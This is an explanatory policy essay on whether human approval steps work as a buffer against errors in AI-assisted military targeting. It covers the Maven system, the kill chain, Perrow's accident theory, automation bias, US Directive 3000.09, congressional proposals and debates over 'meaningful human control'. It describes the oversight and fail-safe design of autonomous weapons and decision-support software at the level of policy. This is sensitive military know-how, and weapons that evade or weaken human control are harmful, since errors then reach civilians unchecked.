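# Human review as a buffer against error in AI-assisted weapons decisions

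## What would a human approval step have to do to loosen a tightly coupled system?

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

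Software that works at this pace will sometimes be wrong, and officials usually reply that a person approves every target before anyone attacks it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) notes that Pentagon policy still requires people to select all targets. The person is meant to act as a buffer. In the study of accidents, a buffer is anything between two steps (time, stock, a check, a stop) that keeps a failure in the first from immediately passing to the second.

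### Perrow's theory of accidents

Much of the thinking about buffers goes back to the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he identified two properties of dangerous systems. A system has interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or easily see. It has tight coupling when its steps follow one another so quickly and in such a fixed order that an error spreads before anyone can intervene. The second term comes from mechanics, where it means that there is no slack or buffer between two parts. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the character of the system, even if they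 are rare.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, retells the Three Mile Island accident, a model case of failure in a tightly coupled system, with weapons in mind. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the indicator light that showed it was closed. A pressure-release valve then opened, as it should, but stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve, and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. The damage came from the combination of small faults, and from a process that continued while the operators were still guessing at what was wrong.

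Faults in loosely coupled systems tend to stay where they started. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) credits the safety of air traffic control to deliberate decoupling. Designers divide the airspace into sectors that barely interact, with strict rules for handing an aircraft from one to the next. Controllers keep aircraft far apart so there is time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime has similar slack, since the crew can delay a landing or divert the aircraft. That slack shrinks in wartime, when speed becomes a goal in itself.

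Spare distance, permission to wait and a second place to land all give people time to notice an error and another way to respond to it. Nobody has time to improvise these in a tightly coupled process, so its designers have to build them in beforehand.

### One strike, from sensor to damage report

Suppose a drone films a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher. US forces call the six steps that follow (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) the "kill chain".

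The drone's video enters Maven along with data from many other sources; in 2024 US Central Command's version drew on 179, CSIS reports. A computer-vision model detects the truck and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. Analysts use other sensors to confirm what the truck is and where it is, and they keep it in view as it moves. They can also accept or correct the software's label. The truck is then nominated, meaning that a system or an analyst puts it up for approval as a target. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, explains the technology with an example in which the software supplies a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the software pairs available aircraft with suitable munitions.

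Under the US military's joint targeting doctrine, *JP 3-60* (2018), the "target" step opens with validation. Staff check the truck against the commander's objectives, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists of places that forces may not strike. They then choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage. The step ends with a decision to approve or refuse the strike, and the "engage" step cannot begin without approval. Approval can therefore turn a mistake in a database into an order to an aircrew, who confirm the identification once more and release the weapon. Sensors then observe the result. The software can use the damage reports to produce new output, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, so the results of one strike feed into later ones.

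The time between these steps varies widely. For planned attacks, staff usually work 72 to 96 hours ahead, and the commander approves, refuses or amends a whole list of targets. For a target that turns up during the day's operations, the process may have to finish within minutes. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, advises commanders to save time in these cases by running the steps simultaneously. When one aircraft can both find and hit the target, the last steps may be completed without a lengthy approval process. In Perrow's terms, this deliberately tightens the coupling. There are sound military reasons for doing so, since a mobile target such as a truck may leave before a slower process finishes.

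Software tightens the coupling further. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched a cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Nobody had designed the manual hand-offs as safeguards, and they must have introduced plenty of errors. But they provided slack, because each one gave somebody a chance to look at the target again, though how often anyone caught a mistake that way is unknown.

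The gap after approval is also closing. *Special Report* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, describes a Palantir set-up in which a person approves the target and the software then connects the sensor to the weapon. Soldiers in trials approved targets on a phone or tablet. In another example, the target data went straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to release the missile. As the other gaps close, the approval step has to provide the protection that was once spread along the chain.

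### Delay, filter and stop

A human approval step can act as a buffer in three ways. It can gain time by delaying the process, filter nominations by rejecting wrong ones and letting correct ones through, or stop a run of failures that has already begun. The assurance that "a human approves every strike" doesn't specify which of these the human does.

A reviewer of any rank who holds every nomination for ten minutes and then approves it loosens the system a little, because in that time an analyst might withdraw the nomination or a drone might show a family coming out of the house. But somebody else has to notice the error and reach the reviewer in time. If nobody does, and ten nominations in a hundred are wrong, ten wrong attacks follow, each ten minutes late. At Three Mile Island, a valve was stuck open for more than two hours, but the time did the operators little good because no instrument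 showed them it was open.

A reviewer works as a filter only if the catch rate, the share of wrong nominations refused, is higher than the false refusal rate, the share of correct nominations refused. The ten-minute reviewer refuses nothing, so both rates are zero. Both would be 100 per cent for a reviewer who refused everything and about 50 per cent for one who tossed a coin, so none of these three works as a filter. The value of a given gap between the rates depends on the volume of nominations and the time available for each.

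Filtering does not always take long. On 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, two US F-15E aircraft went after a mobile radar in Serbia. One launched a weapon towards coordinates supplied by the air operations centre, and an officer on board steered it using an infra-red sensor in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar. Scharre tells the story to illustrate the human's several roles, but it also shows that filtering can happen without a planned pause. The officer had about nine seconds to act and a fresh view of the target that the people who picked the coordinates apparently lacked.

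A reviewer who sees only the software's own summary has no independent view. This can lead to a common-cause failure, in which two safeguards fail at once because both depend on the same thing. The Fukushima nuclear plant had grid power and 13 backup generators, but in 2011 an earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami it caused disabled 12 of the generators. In targeting, if a database lists a clinic as a barracks, the software will be wrong, and so will a reviewer who checks the software against the same database.

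Experts disagree about how well human review currently filters out errors. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", partly because it lets people check the software's labels quickly and easily. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the system has already framed the decision before a person reviews it, and that people cannot easily verify its recommendations under time pressure. Both may be right about different errors. A reviewer who looks quickly at the image will see that the software has labelled a bus "tank", but not that a building's use has changed if its roof looks the same as before.

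Scharre's strongest case for human approval is that it lets a person stop a weapon that has begun hitting the wrong targets. He compares several weapons that home in on enemy radars and supposes that each has the same fault, which makes it mistake friendly or civilian objects for radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and a person launches each one at a known or likely radar. After one bad shot, the operator can decline to fire the next. The Harpy, a munition that circles for more than two and a half hours and picks its own target, has more opportunity to find a wrong one, though it can hit only once. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles, hypothetical when Scharre wrote, could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If the same drone had to radio for approval before each shot, a person could stop it after the first mistake. The cases differ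 in how much the weapon can do before somebody can intervene. The concern grows with the number of drones, since all drones of the same type share any software flaw, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

Scharre concludes from this that a human in the loop "creates a buffer in the system" and so reduces its coupling. He compares the person to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, a rule that halts trading when prices fall too fast. US regulators turned to such rules after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes. The comparison is apt in one respect, because a circuit breaker does not judge whether any particular trade is sound, and a reviewer who missed the first error can still prevent the fifth.

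In other respects, the comparison with a circuit breaker overstates what a reviewer can do. A circuit breaker trips at a price that the exchange can measure, while a reviewer has to find out that something has gone wrong, and that information arrives slowly. Under *JP 3-60*, the first assessment after a strike confirms that the weapon hit and estimates the physical damage, so a bomb that flattened the wrong building would pass. Scharre's argument also assumes a separate approval for each engagement. A commander who approves a list of several hundred targets makes a single decision, which creates no break between the attacks. Stopping them is then up to the aircrews, or to a commander with the authority and nerve to suspend the whole list.

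### What the person is there for

Scharre sorts the human's work in today's weapons into three roles, and the officer over Serbia filled all three at once. As an essential operator, the person does something the weapon needs to work properly. As a moral agent, the person judges whether force is appropriate at all, for instance whether destroying a target is worth the likely harm to civilians. As a fail-safe, the person can change or halt the operation if the weapon begins to fail or circumstances change.

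The human reviewer does the filtering and stopping as a fail-safe. Reviewers are harder to score when they also act as moral agents, because they may refuse a nomination even when the software has identified everything correctly. For example, a truck can be the launcher it appears to be and still stand next to a full hospital. "Wrong nomination" therefore has to include targets that it would be unlawful or excessive to attack. A test that scores reviewers on identification alone will count some good refusals as errors.

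Automation displaces the essential operator, the person a weapon cannot work without. C-RAM, the US system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, tracks them by radar and automatically blocks fire into the airspace around friendly aircraft. A human operator checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise the shot. Scharre admires this design because its mechanical and human safeguards overlap. But the weapon could do everything else without the operator. An officer steering a missile has to watch the picture, while someone who only has to press a button can do it without looking. Scharre therefore insists on training and a culture of active participation, without which the human is in the loop "in name only".

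A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it attacks, while one with a human on the loop attacks unless a person stops it. If the reviewer is absent or confused, the first system does not attack and the second does. In 2016, Scharre counted at least 30 countries that had defensive weapons with an on-the-loop mode, for attacks too fast or too numerous for people to approve each shot. Decision-support systems do not fit neatly into either category because they make recommendations and do not fire. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, does not cover them.

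### Trusting the machine too much or too little

A reviewer with the right position and powers can still add no protection against error because of automation bias, which means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. This bias produces errors of commission, in which the reviewer follows wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it, for example by approving a strike on a "command post" while the video shows market stalls. It also produces errors of omission, in which the reviewer misses something because the software did not flag it. A reviewer may, for example, never ask about the building next door because no warning appeared on the screen.

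Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject algorithmic advice that is at least as good as their own judgment or another person's. It raises the false refusal rate, and false refusals also harm people. The launcher that the reviewer spared may fire that night, or the commander may turn to a substitute target that analysts chose by hand on weaker evidence.

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) considers the human in the loop a source of false security, because people over-rely on machines even when there is contrary evidence. She also describes cases where human intervention makes things worse. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick because the flight computer sets the climb more reliably and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual,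 they must stay out of the loop and monitor closely. Scharre noted a similar problem in chess. By 2016, a human partner added nothing to a chess program when each move had to come within 30 to 60 seconds, and might even introduce mistakes. A reviewer with too little time can therefore be worse than no reviewer, even if the reviewer is unbiased.

### Can a safeguard make things worse?

Perrow distrusted added safeguards on more general grounds. The usual ones make a system more complex, which can produce new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow also thought that backups encourage people to take risks.

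An approval step is open to both objections. It needs a screen, a communications link and people on shift. An enemy can jam the link, so someone has to decide in advance whether the weapon should then hold its fire or continue the attack. The step could also lead both analysts and commanders to take more risks. Analysts who know that a commander will review their work may nominate targets on weaker evidence, and a commander who knows that analysts have already validated a target may check it less carefully.

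Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's case against redundancy but argue that he considered no other engineering remedy. Designers can also decouple the parts, simplify them, or add an interlock, a device that blocks one action until another has taken place. These measures often make a system less complex. They also do not require anyone to predict every failure. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink.

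A plain veto can loosen a tightly coupled system while adding little complexity. It adds one rule, that no weapon leaves the aircraft without a person's approval, and if the link or the screen fails, the attack does not happen. That is enough to delay or stop an attack. To filter out wrong nominations, the reviewer also needs a source of information that the software did not supply, someone to interpret it, and time to compare it with the nomination. Each of these brings back some of the complexity that the plain veto avoids.

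## What does US policy require of the human?

US officials who promise that a person will decide on the use of force often point to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), that November. A change in May 2017 only updated organisational titles and references. President Biden's deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved a full reissue, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect that January.

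The core requirement has stayed almost the same throughout. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This wording includes no approval step and doesn't specify who has to judge what, or when.

### Reading the clause

The duty falls first on the people who design and buy the weapon, who must make it possible for operators to exercise judgment. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment. Before a weapon that needs senior approval is fielded, officials must verify that the controls, doctrine and training have demonstrably made judgment possible.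 But a weapon could pass all these checks and still have an operator who approves everything, because the checks concern what the operator is able to do rather than what the operator actually does.

The clause also doesn't require a separate judgment about each target. An officer who launches a Harpy, the circling anti-radar munition, decides on the area, the time and the kind of target, and in that sense exercises judgment over the use of force. The directive has to accept this kind of judgment because it applies the clause to weapons that select targets by themselves after activation, and no such weapon could comply if a person had to approve every target. In 2023 the Department of Defense made it clearer that judgment during planning counts. Officials who review a new design must now check that it allows judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", words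 that were absent in 2012.

Judgment before launch can prevent some errors. A planner can see that a search area contains a hospital, or that friendly radars are operating there. But unlike the officer steering the weapon over Serbia, a planner cannot catch a mistake that appears only after launch.

US policy does not define "appropriate." The 2023 glossary defines even ordinary words such as "operator" (a person who operates a platform or weapon system), but not "human judgment" or its levels. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the vagueness is deliberate. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which the weapon operates.

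The glossary entry on "failure" defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The drafters thus weighed the catch rate against the false refusal rate, but they put no number on "acceptable".

The directive is firmer about when and where a weapon may attack. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period that matches the commander's intentions and, since 2023, within a matching geographic area. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. These limits act as a buffer even when nobody has noticed an error, much like the exchange's circuit breaker. They cap the damage, but the weapon's mistakes can still affect anything inside the permitted area and period.

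### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator has to do after activation. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". One type, the operator-supervised system, has a human on the loop who can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

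US policy classes a weapon as semi-autonomous even if its software finds, identifies and tracks possible targets, brings them to the operator's attention, ranks the ones selected and times the shot, as long as the operator decides which to engage. The category also includes missiles that start looking for their target only after launch. The operator of such a missile chooses a target but may never see what the missile hits. The crew relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the selected target will be the only one in the seeker's view when it switches on.

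A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not a type of target, such as every tank of a given model. The distinction can become less clear as time passes. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Somebody selected the formation, but it is doubtful whether that selection still covers a lone tank under a tree, which the drones would now have to pick out themselves.

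Some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because of how a military operates them. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. If only a setting or standing order requires that human decision, a commander under pressure can remove the requirement far more easily than a physical interlock. The directive addresses this by forbidding commanders to use or modify a weapon in any way that requires senior approval until they have it.

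Three officials must give that approval, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check whether the weapon meets the human-judgment clause and the limits on time and area, and they examine the risk to anyone who is not a target, the test results and the legal review. The directive does not ban any category of weapon outright.

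Several kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one, provided they target objects and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means against objects, such as some forms of electronic attack.

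The defensive exemptions have grown since 2012, when the Department of Defense limited them to crewed installations and platforms. The 2023 reissue added uncrewed craft and networked defences in which the weapon is located away from the base it protects.

The reissue also left out the 2012 requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and attack new targets by itself if it loses its communications link. The omission probably matters less than it seems, because a drone designed to do this would count as autonomous and need senior review. But designers now have to work out from the definitions what a weapon should do when an enemy jams the link to its reviewer, which the 2012 version stated plainly.

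In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. The human-judgment clause still applies, but fewer people then check whether a weapon complies with it.

### "Always in the loop"

In a June 2026 statement to the news outlet NOTUS, a Defense Department official cited the directive to support the claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

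The 2023 directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop", and it provides for weapons that can fire without human approval. The claim that it requires a human in the loop is hardest to reconcile with the operator-supervised defences, which do not even need senior review.

The official may have been describing practice rather than policy. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and of no official statement that it had not. Or the official may have counted the person who activates the weapon as being in the loop. The assurance would then be true of almost any weapon, since somebody has to switch it on, and would not show whether anyone checks the targets.

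The military's targeting doctrine, *JP 3-60*, requires a person to approve a target before a planned attack, and is stricter on this point than the directive. The directive's requirements for testing, controls and training would help a commander make that decision well, but they apply only to weapons.

### Software that recommends but does not fire

The 2023 reissue excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so it does not cover Maven or other decision-support systems.

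Suppose Maven nominates the truck from the earlier example, a commander approves it and an aircraft fires a homing missile. The directive covers the missile, which easily meets the definition of semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The directive does not cover how that person came to select the truck. Its requirements for readable displays, clear feedback and data sources that people can audit apply to the missile's controls, not to the screen with the yellow box.

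The directive applies to software on board an armed drone that points out possible targets to an operator, because that software is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. It would not apply if the same software ran on a server in a headquarters and sent its suggestions to an officer who passed the chosen ones to the drone, even though the officer could be just as likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

The law of war and the rules of engagement bind the people who use decision-support software. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which the directive reprints, are worded for its AI in general and call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". But these duties and principles do not include the directive's list of what somebody must verify before a system goes into use. A Just Security article predicts that the gap will widen as companies offer AI agents that draw up whole courses of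 action for a commander, because the Pentagon's categories describe individual weapons and the autonomy may be elsewhere in the network.

### The dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new contracting policy under which suppliers must allow the military "any lawful use" of their AI models. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, this led to a clash with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. By late February the Pentagon had issued an ultimatum, the Associated Press reported (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Liang calls the measures the Pentagon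 took against the company in February and March coercive and unprecedented.

The directive could not have settled this dispute, because Anthropic wanted to keep a prohibition and the directive requires only a review, after which officials may approve a fully autonomous weapon. "Any lawful use" permits even more, because the directive is department policy and the department can change it. The Pentagon has a serious argument that elected governments and their commanders should decide how to fight, and that a supplier should not hold a veto. Still, Anthropic's safeguard would have been an unusual buffer against error, because nobody in the chain of command could have lifted it quickly.

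President Trump sided with the Pentagon on this point in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend or prevent its use. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

### The order to rewrite the directive

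The same memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

Trump's memorandum does not use the words "human judgment", and it mentions human oversight only to accuse America's competitors of neglecting it. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable, and AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop, who watches the weapon and can stop it, would satisfy that definition. A person who reads the damage reports afterwards and has the software changed might also satisfy it. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to keep or drop the old clause.

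A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He warned that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might deliberately trigger such accidents so that allies would close their bases and airspace to US forces. Two of his six questions named decision-support systems, which the directive leaves out. He asked how the new version would protect US troops from faulty targeting recommendations, and which staff were working to prevent civilian harm from such software. He asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter.

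The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text, with its human-judgment clause, is the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same deadline, so some of the current policy may be secret.

Meanwhile, Hegseth announced plans at the end of September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robotic weapons across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a memo of 30 November, the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and guidance for the forces was due on 4 December. The milestones she lists do not include a new version of the directive.

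### What Congress might add

Congress could write a standard into law, and in June 2026 both chambers considered doing so in the annual defence authorisation bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. Most of the relevant text came from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it.

According to Liang, the committee's wording would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive uses the same phrase but requires only that systems be designed to allow such judgment. An operator who approves every nomination unread may comply with the directive but would violate the committee's wording, though the violation could be hard to prove. The committee also listed what the systems need: supervision by a person, a way to intervene or end an attack, fail-safes that allow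 manual control, enough data for the operator to monitor the system, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

NOTUS reports that the Senate bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks unless the process includes "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that the bill does not describe what that judgment would look like. This restriction would apply to at least some decision-support software as well as weapons.

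The committee adopted substantial parts of a bill that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, had written with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. It also added a proposal from Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton that would require the Pentagon to assess how the use of AI affects the "maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". This may prove important for human review, because an officer who has never assembled the evidence for a target by hand may struggle to notice what is missing when software does it.

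Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which addresses design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The committee did not adopt her ban, but it did prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Carson, Steinhauser and Beall (2026), who each lead an AI policy group, urged the armed services committees of both chambers to keep people in control of lethal decisions.

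The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version on 5 June that defers more to the Pentagon. It would order the department to revise the directive. But the revised directive would have to cover decision support used in mission planning, because lawmakers worried about AI that generates target lists, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change".

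By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate had only its committee's text (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee released the final version on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). How it treats human judgment depends on whose wording the negotiators kept. The Senate committee's wording would put the duty in a statute, so no later administration could undo it by reissuing a directive. The House's wording would leave the content of the duty to the Pentagon but close the gap for planning software. Either would become law only after both chambers passed the final bill and the president signed it.

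### A standard that fits everything

The best argument for leaving "appropriate" undefined is the range of weapons the directive must cover. A crew defending a base against a salvo of rockets has seconds, and if somebody had to approve each shot, some rockets would get through. A staff planning an attack on a building usually has days and can check the target several times. A single rule for both would either be too strict for the base's defence or loose enough to allow carelessness in planning the attack. According to Just Security, the appropriate level depends on what the weapon does, how much time there is, where it operates and how it might fail.

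A flexible standard is also less likely to become outdated. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 reissue, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. The Republican senator Mike Rounds similarly said that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months. A flat rule that a person must approve every attack would be easy to check, but a person could satisfy it by pressing a button without looking, while a standard that requires "judgment" at least specifies what the person should contribute.

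Nobody can tell when a weapon fails the standard. Suppose one reviewer has ten minutes and a live video feed that the targeting software did not supply, while another has ten seconds and the software's own summary. Both can accept or refuse, so both arrangements arguably allow human judgment. An official who thought the second inappropriate could cite no figure or test to show that it failed the standard. Critics suspect that this suits the Pentagon. One critic, Tsotniashvili, told Small Wars Journal that ambiguity "serves the interest of those deploying these systems". The journal also carried the complaint that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress. The rival international standard of "meaningful human control" has a similar problem, because it is hard to tell when control is "meaningful".

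The 2023 text is much more exact about machines. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for the performance of autonomy in weapons. It sets no matching threshold for the operator, such as the share of wrong targets a trained person should catch. The directive requires realistic trials in which testers could measure that share, but it does not require them to measure it.

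A standard can be both flexible and testable if it varies from weapon to weapon but is definite for each one. Before fielding a weapon, officials could write down what its operator has to decide, with what information and in how much time, and then plant wrong targets in an exercise to see how many the operator refuses. They could set a lower standard for the crew facing rockets than for the planning staff. The senior review would be a natural place to do this, but it covers only weapons that select their own targets. A weapon is semi-autonomous, and exempt from the review, when a person's selection is supposed to keep errors out. The directive does not cover the software that suggests targets to that person.

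The Senate committee's bill would supply some of the missing evidence. Besides the records of target selection, it would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Analysts could begin to calculate a catch rate if units reported wrong nominations as near misses when a reviewer refused them and as failures when they got through. The bill would also make the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as intended. Liang notes that the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in its 2026 budget request.

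## What does "meaningful human control" mean, and why is it disputed?

Article 36, a small British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in April 2013. British ministers had been assuring Parliament that the country's weapons would always remain under human control. In a paper on government policy, the group welcomed the promise and asked what it meant. It wanted ministers to commit to meaningful human control over each attack.

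Richard Moyes, a co-founder of the group, later explained the word "meaningful". He argued that almost everyone objects to a machine that applies force with no human control. But a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, doesn't have control in any sense that matters either. From early on, the phrase was therefore a criticism of nominal human review as well as of machines acting alone. Moyes preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because "appropriate" suggests a standard that changes with the situation.

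The phrase soon reached Geneva, where states began discussing autonomous weapons in May 2014. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Many delegations liked the phrase but could not agree on what it required. The guiding principles states endorsed in 2019, which appear in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, refer to "human-machine interaction" instead.

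### Four accounts of control

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre gave a practical definition in their 2015 primer, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. Scharre had led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive. They set three conditions:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- Operators know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
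- Design, testing and training make their control over the weapon effective.

None of this requires anyone to watch the weapon until it hits. Horowitz and Scharre warned against a definition so strict that soldiers have rarely or never met it. The crew of a Second World War bomber, for example, had only a rough idea of where its bombs would land.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a 2018 paper by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for people to control a machine and remain responsible for what it does, called tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a school bus stops beside the target and the commander would want to call off the attack, the system has to call it off. Tracing means that at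 least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. The "system" can include people and procedures as well as software. The conditions therefore don't require a person to approve each shot, and such approval doesn't guarantee that either condition is met.

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar who studied how air forces plan their strikes, thinks the debate focuses too much on the last person in the chain. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argues that control is exercised through the whole targeting process. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target. Other people have chosen the coordinates, estimated the harm to civilians and given the legal advice. Few people would call such an attack uncontrolled, even though the pilot alone has little control over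 it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, bases its position on them. They require an attacker to aim only at military targets, avoid causing excessive civilian harm and take precautions. These duties fall on people, so people have to be able to foresee and limit what a weapon will do. Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable for people to do this, and any that target people. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) again called for a ban on systems that target people and for limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, which would include a tank but not a house that fighters happen to be using. The ICRC also wants limits on where, how long and how often such a weapon may attack, and a person able to switch it off.

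### Thirty seconds and a confidence score

Suppose software flags a building as an enemy command post, with a confidence score of 87 per cent. The reviewer sees the coordinates and the score, and has thirty seconds to accept or reject.

This arrangement fails Horowitz and Scharre's test. The reviewer does decide consciously, and testing may have shown that the software is well calibrated, meaning that about 87 of every 100 nominations with this score are correct. But whether the attack is lawful also depends on who is inside the building and next door, which the score does not cover. An estimate of civilian harm on the same screen would help if somebody had prepared it carefully and the reviewer had time to read it.

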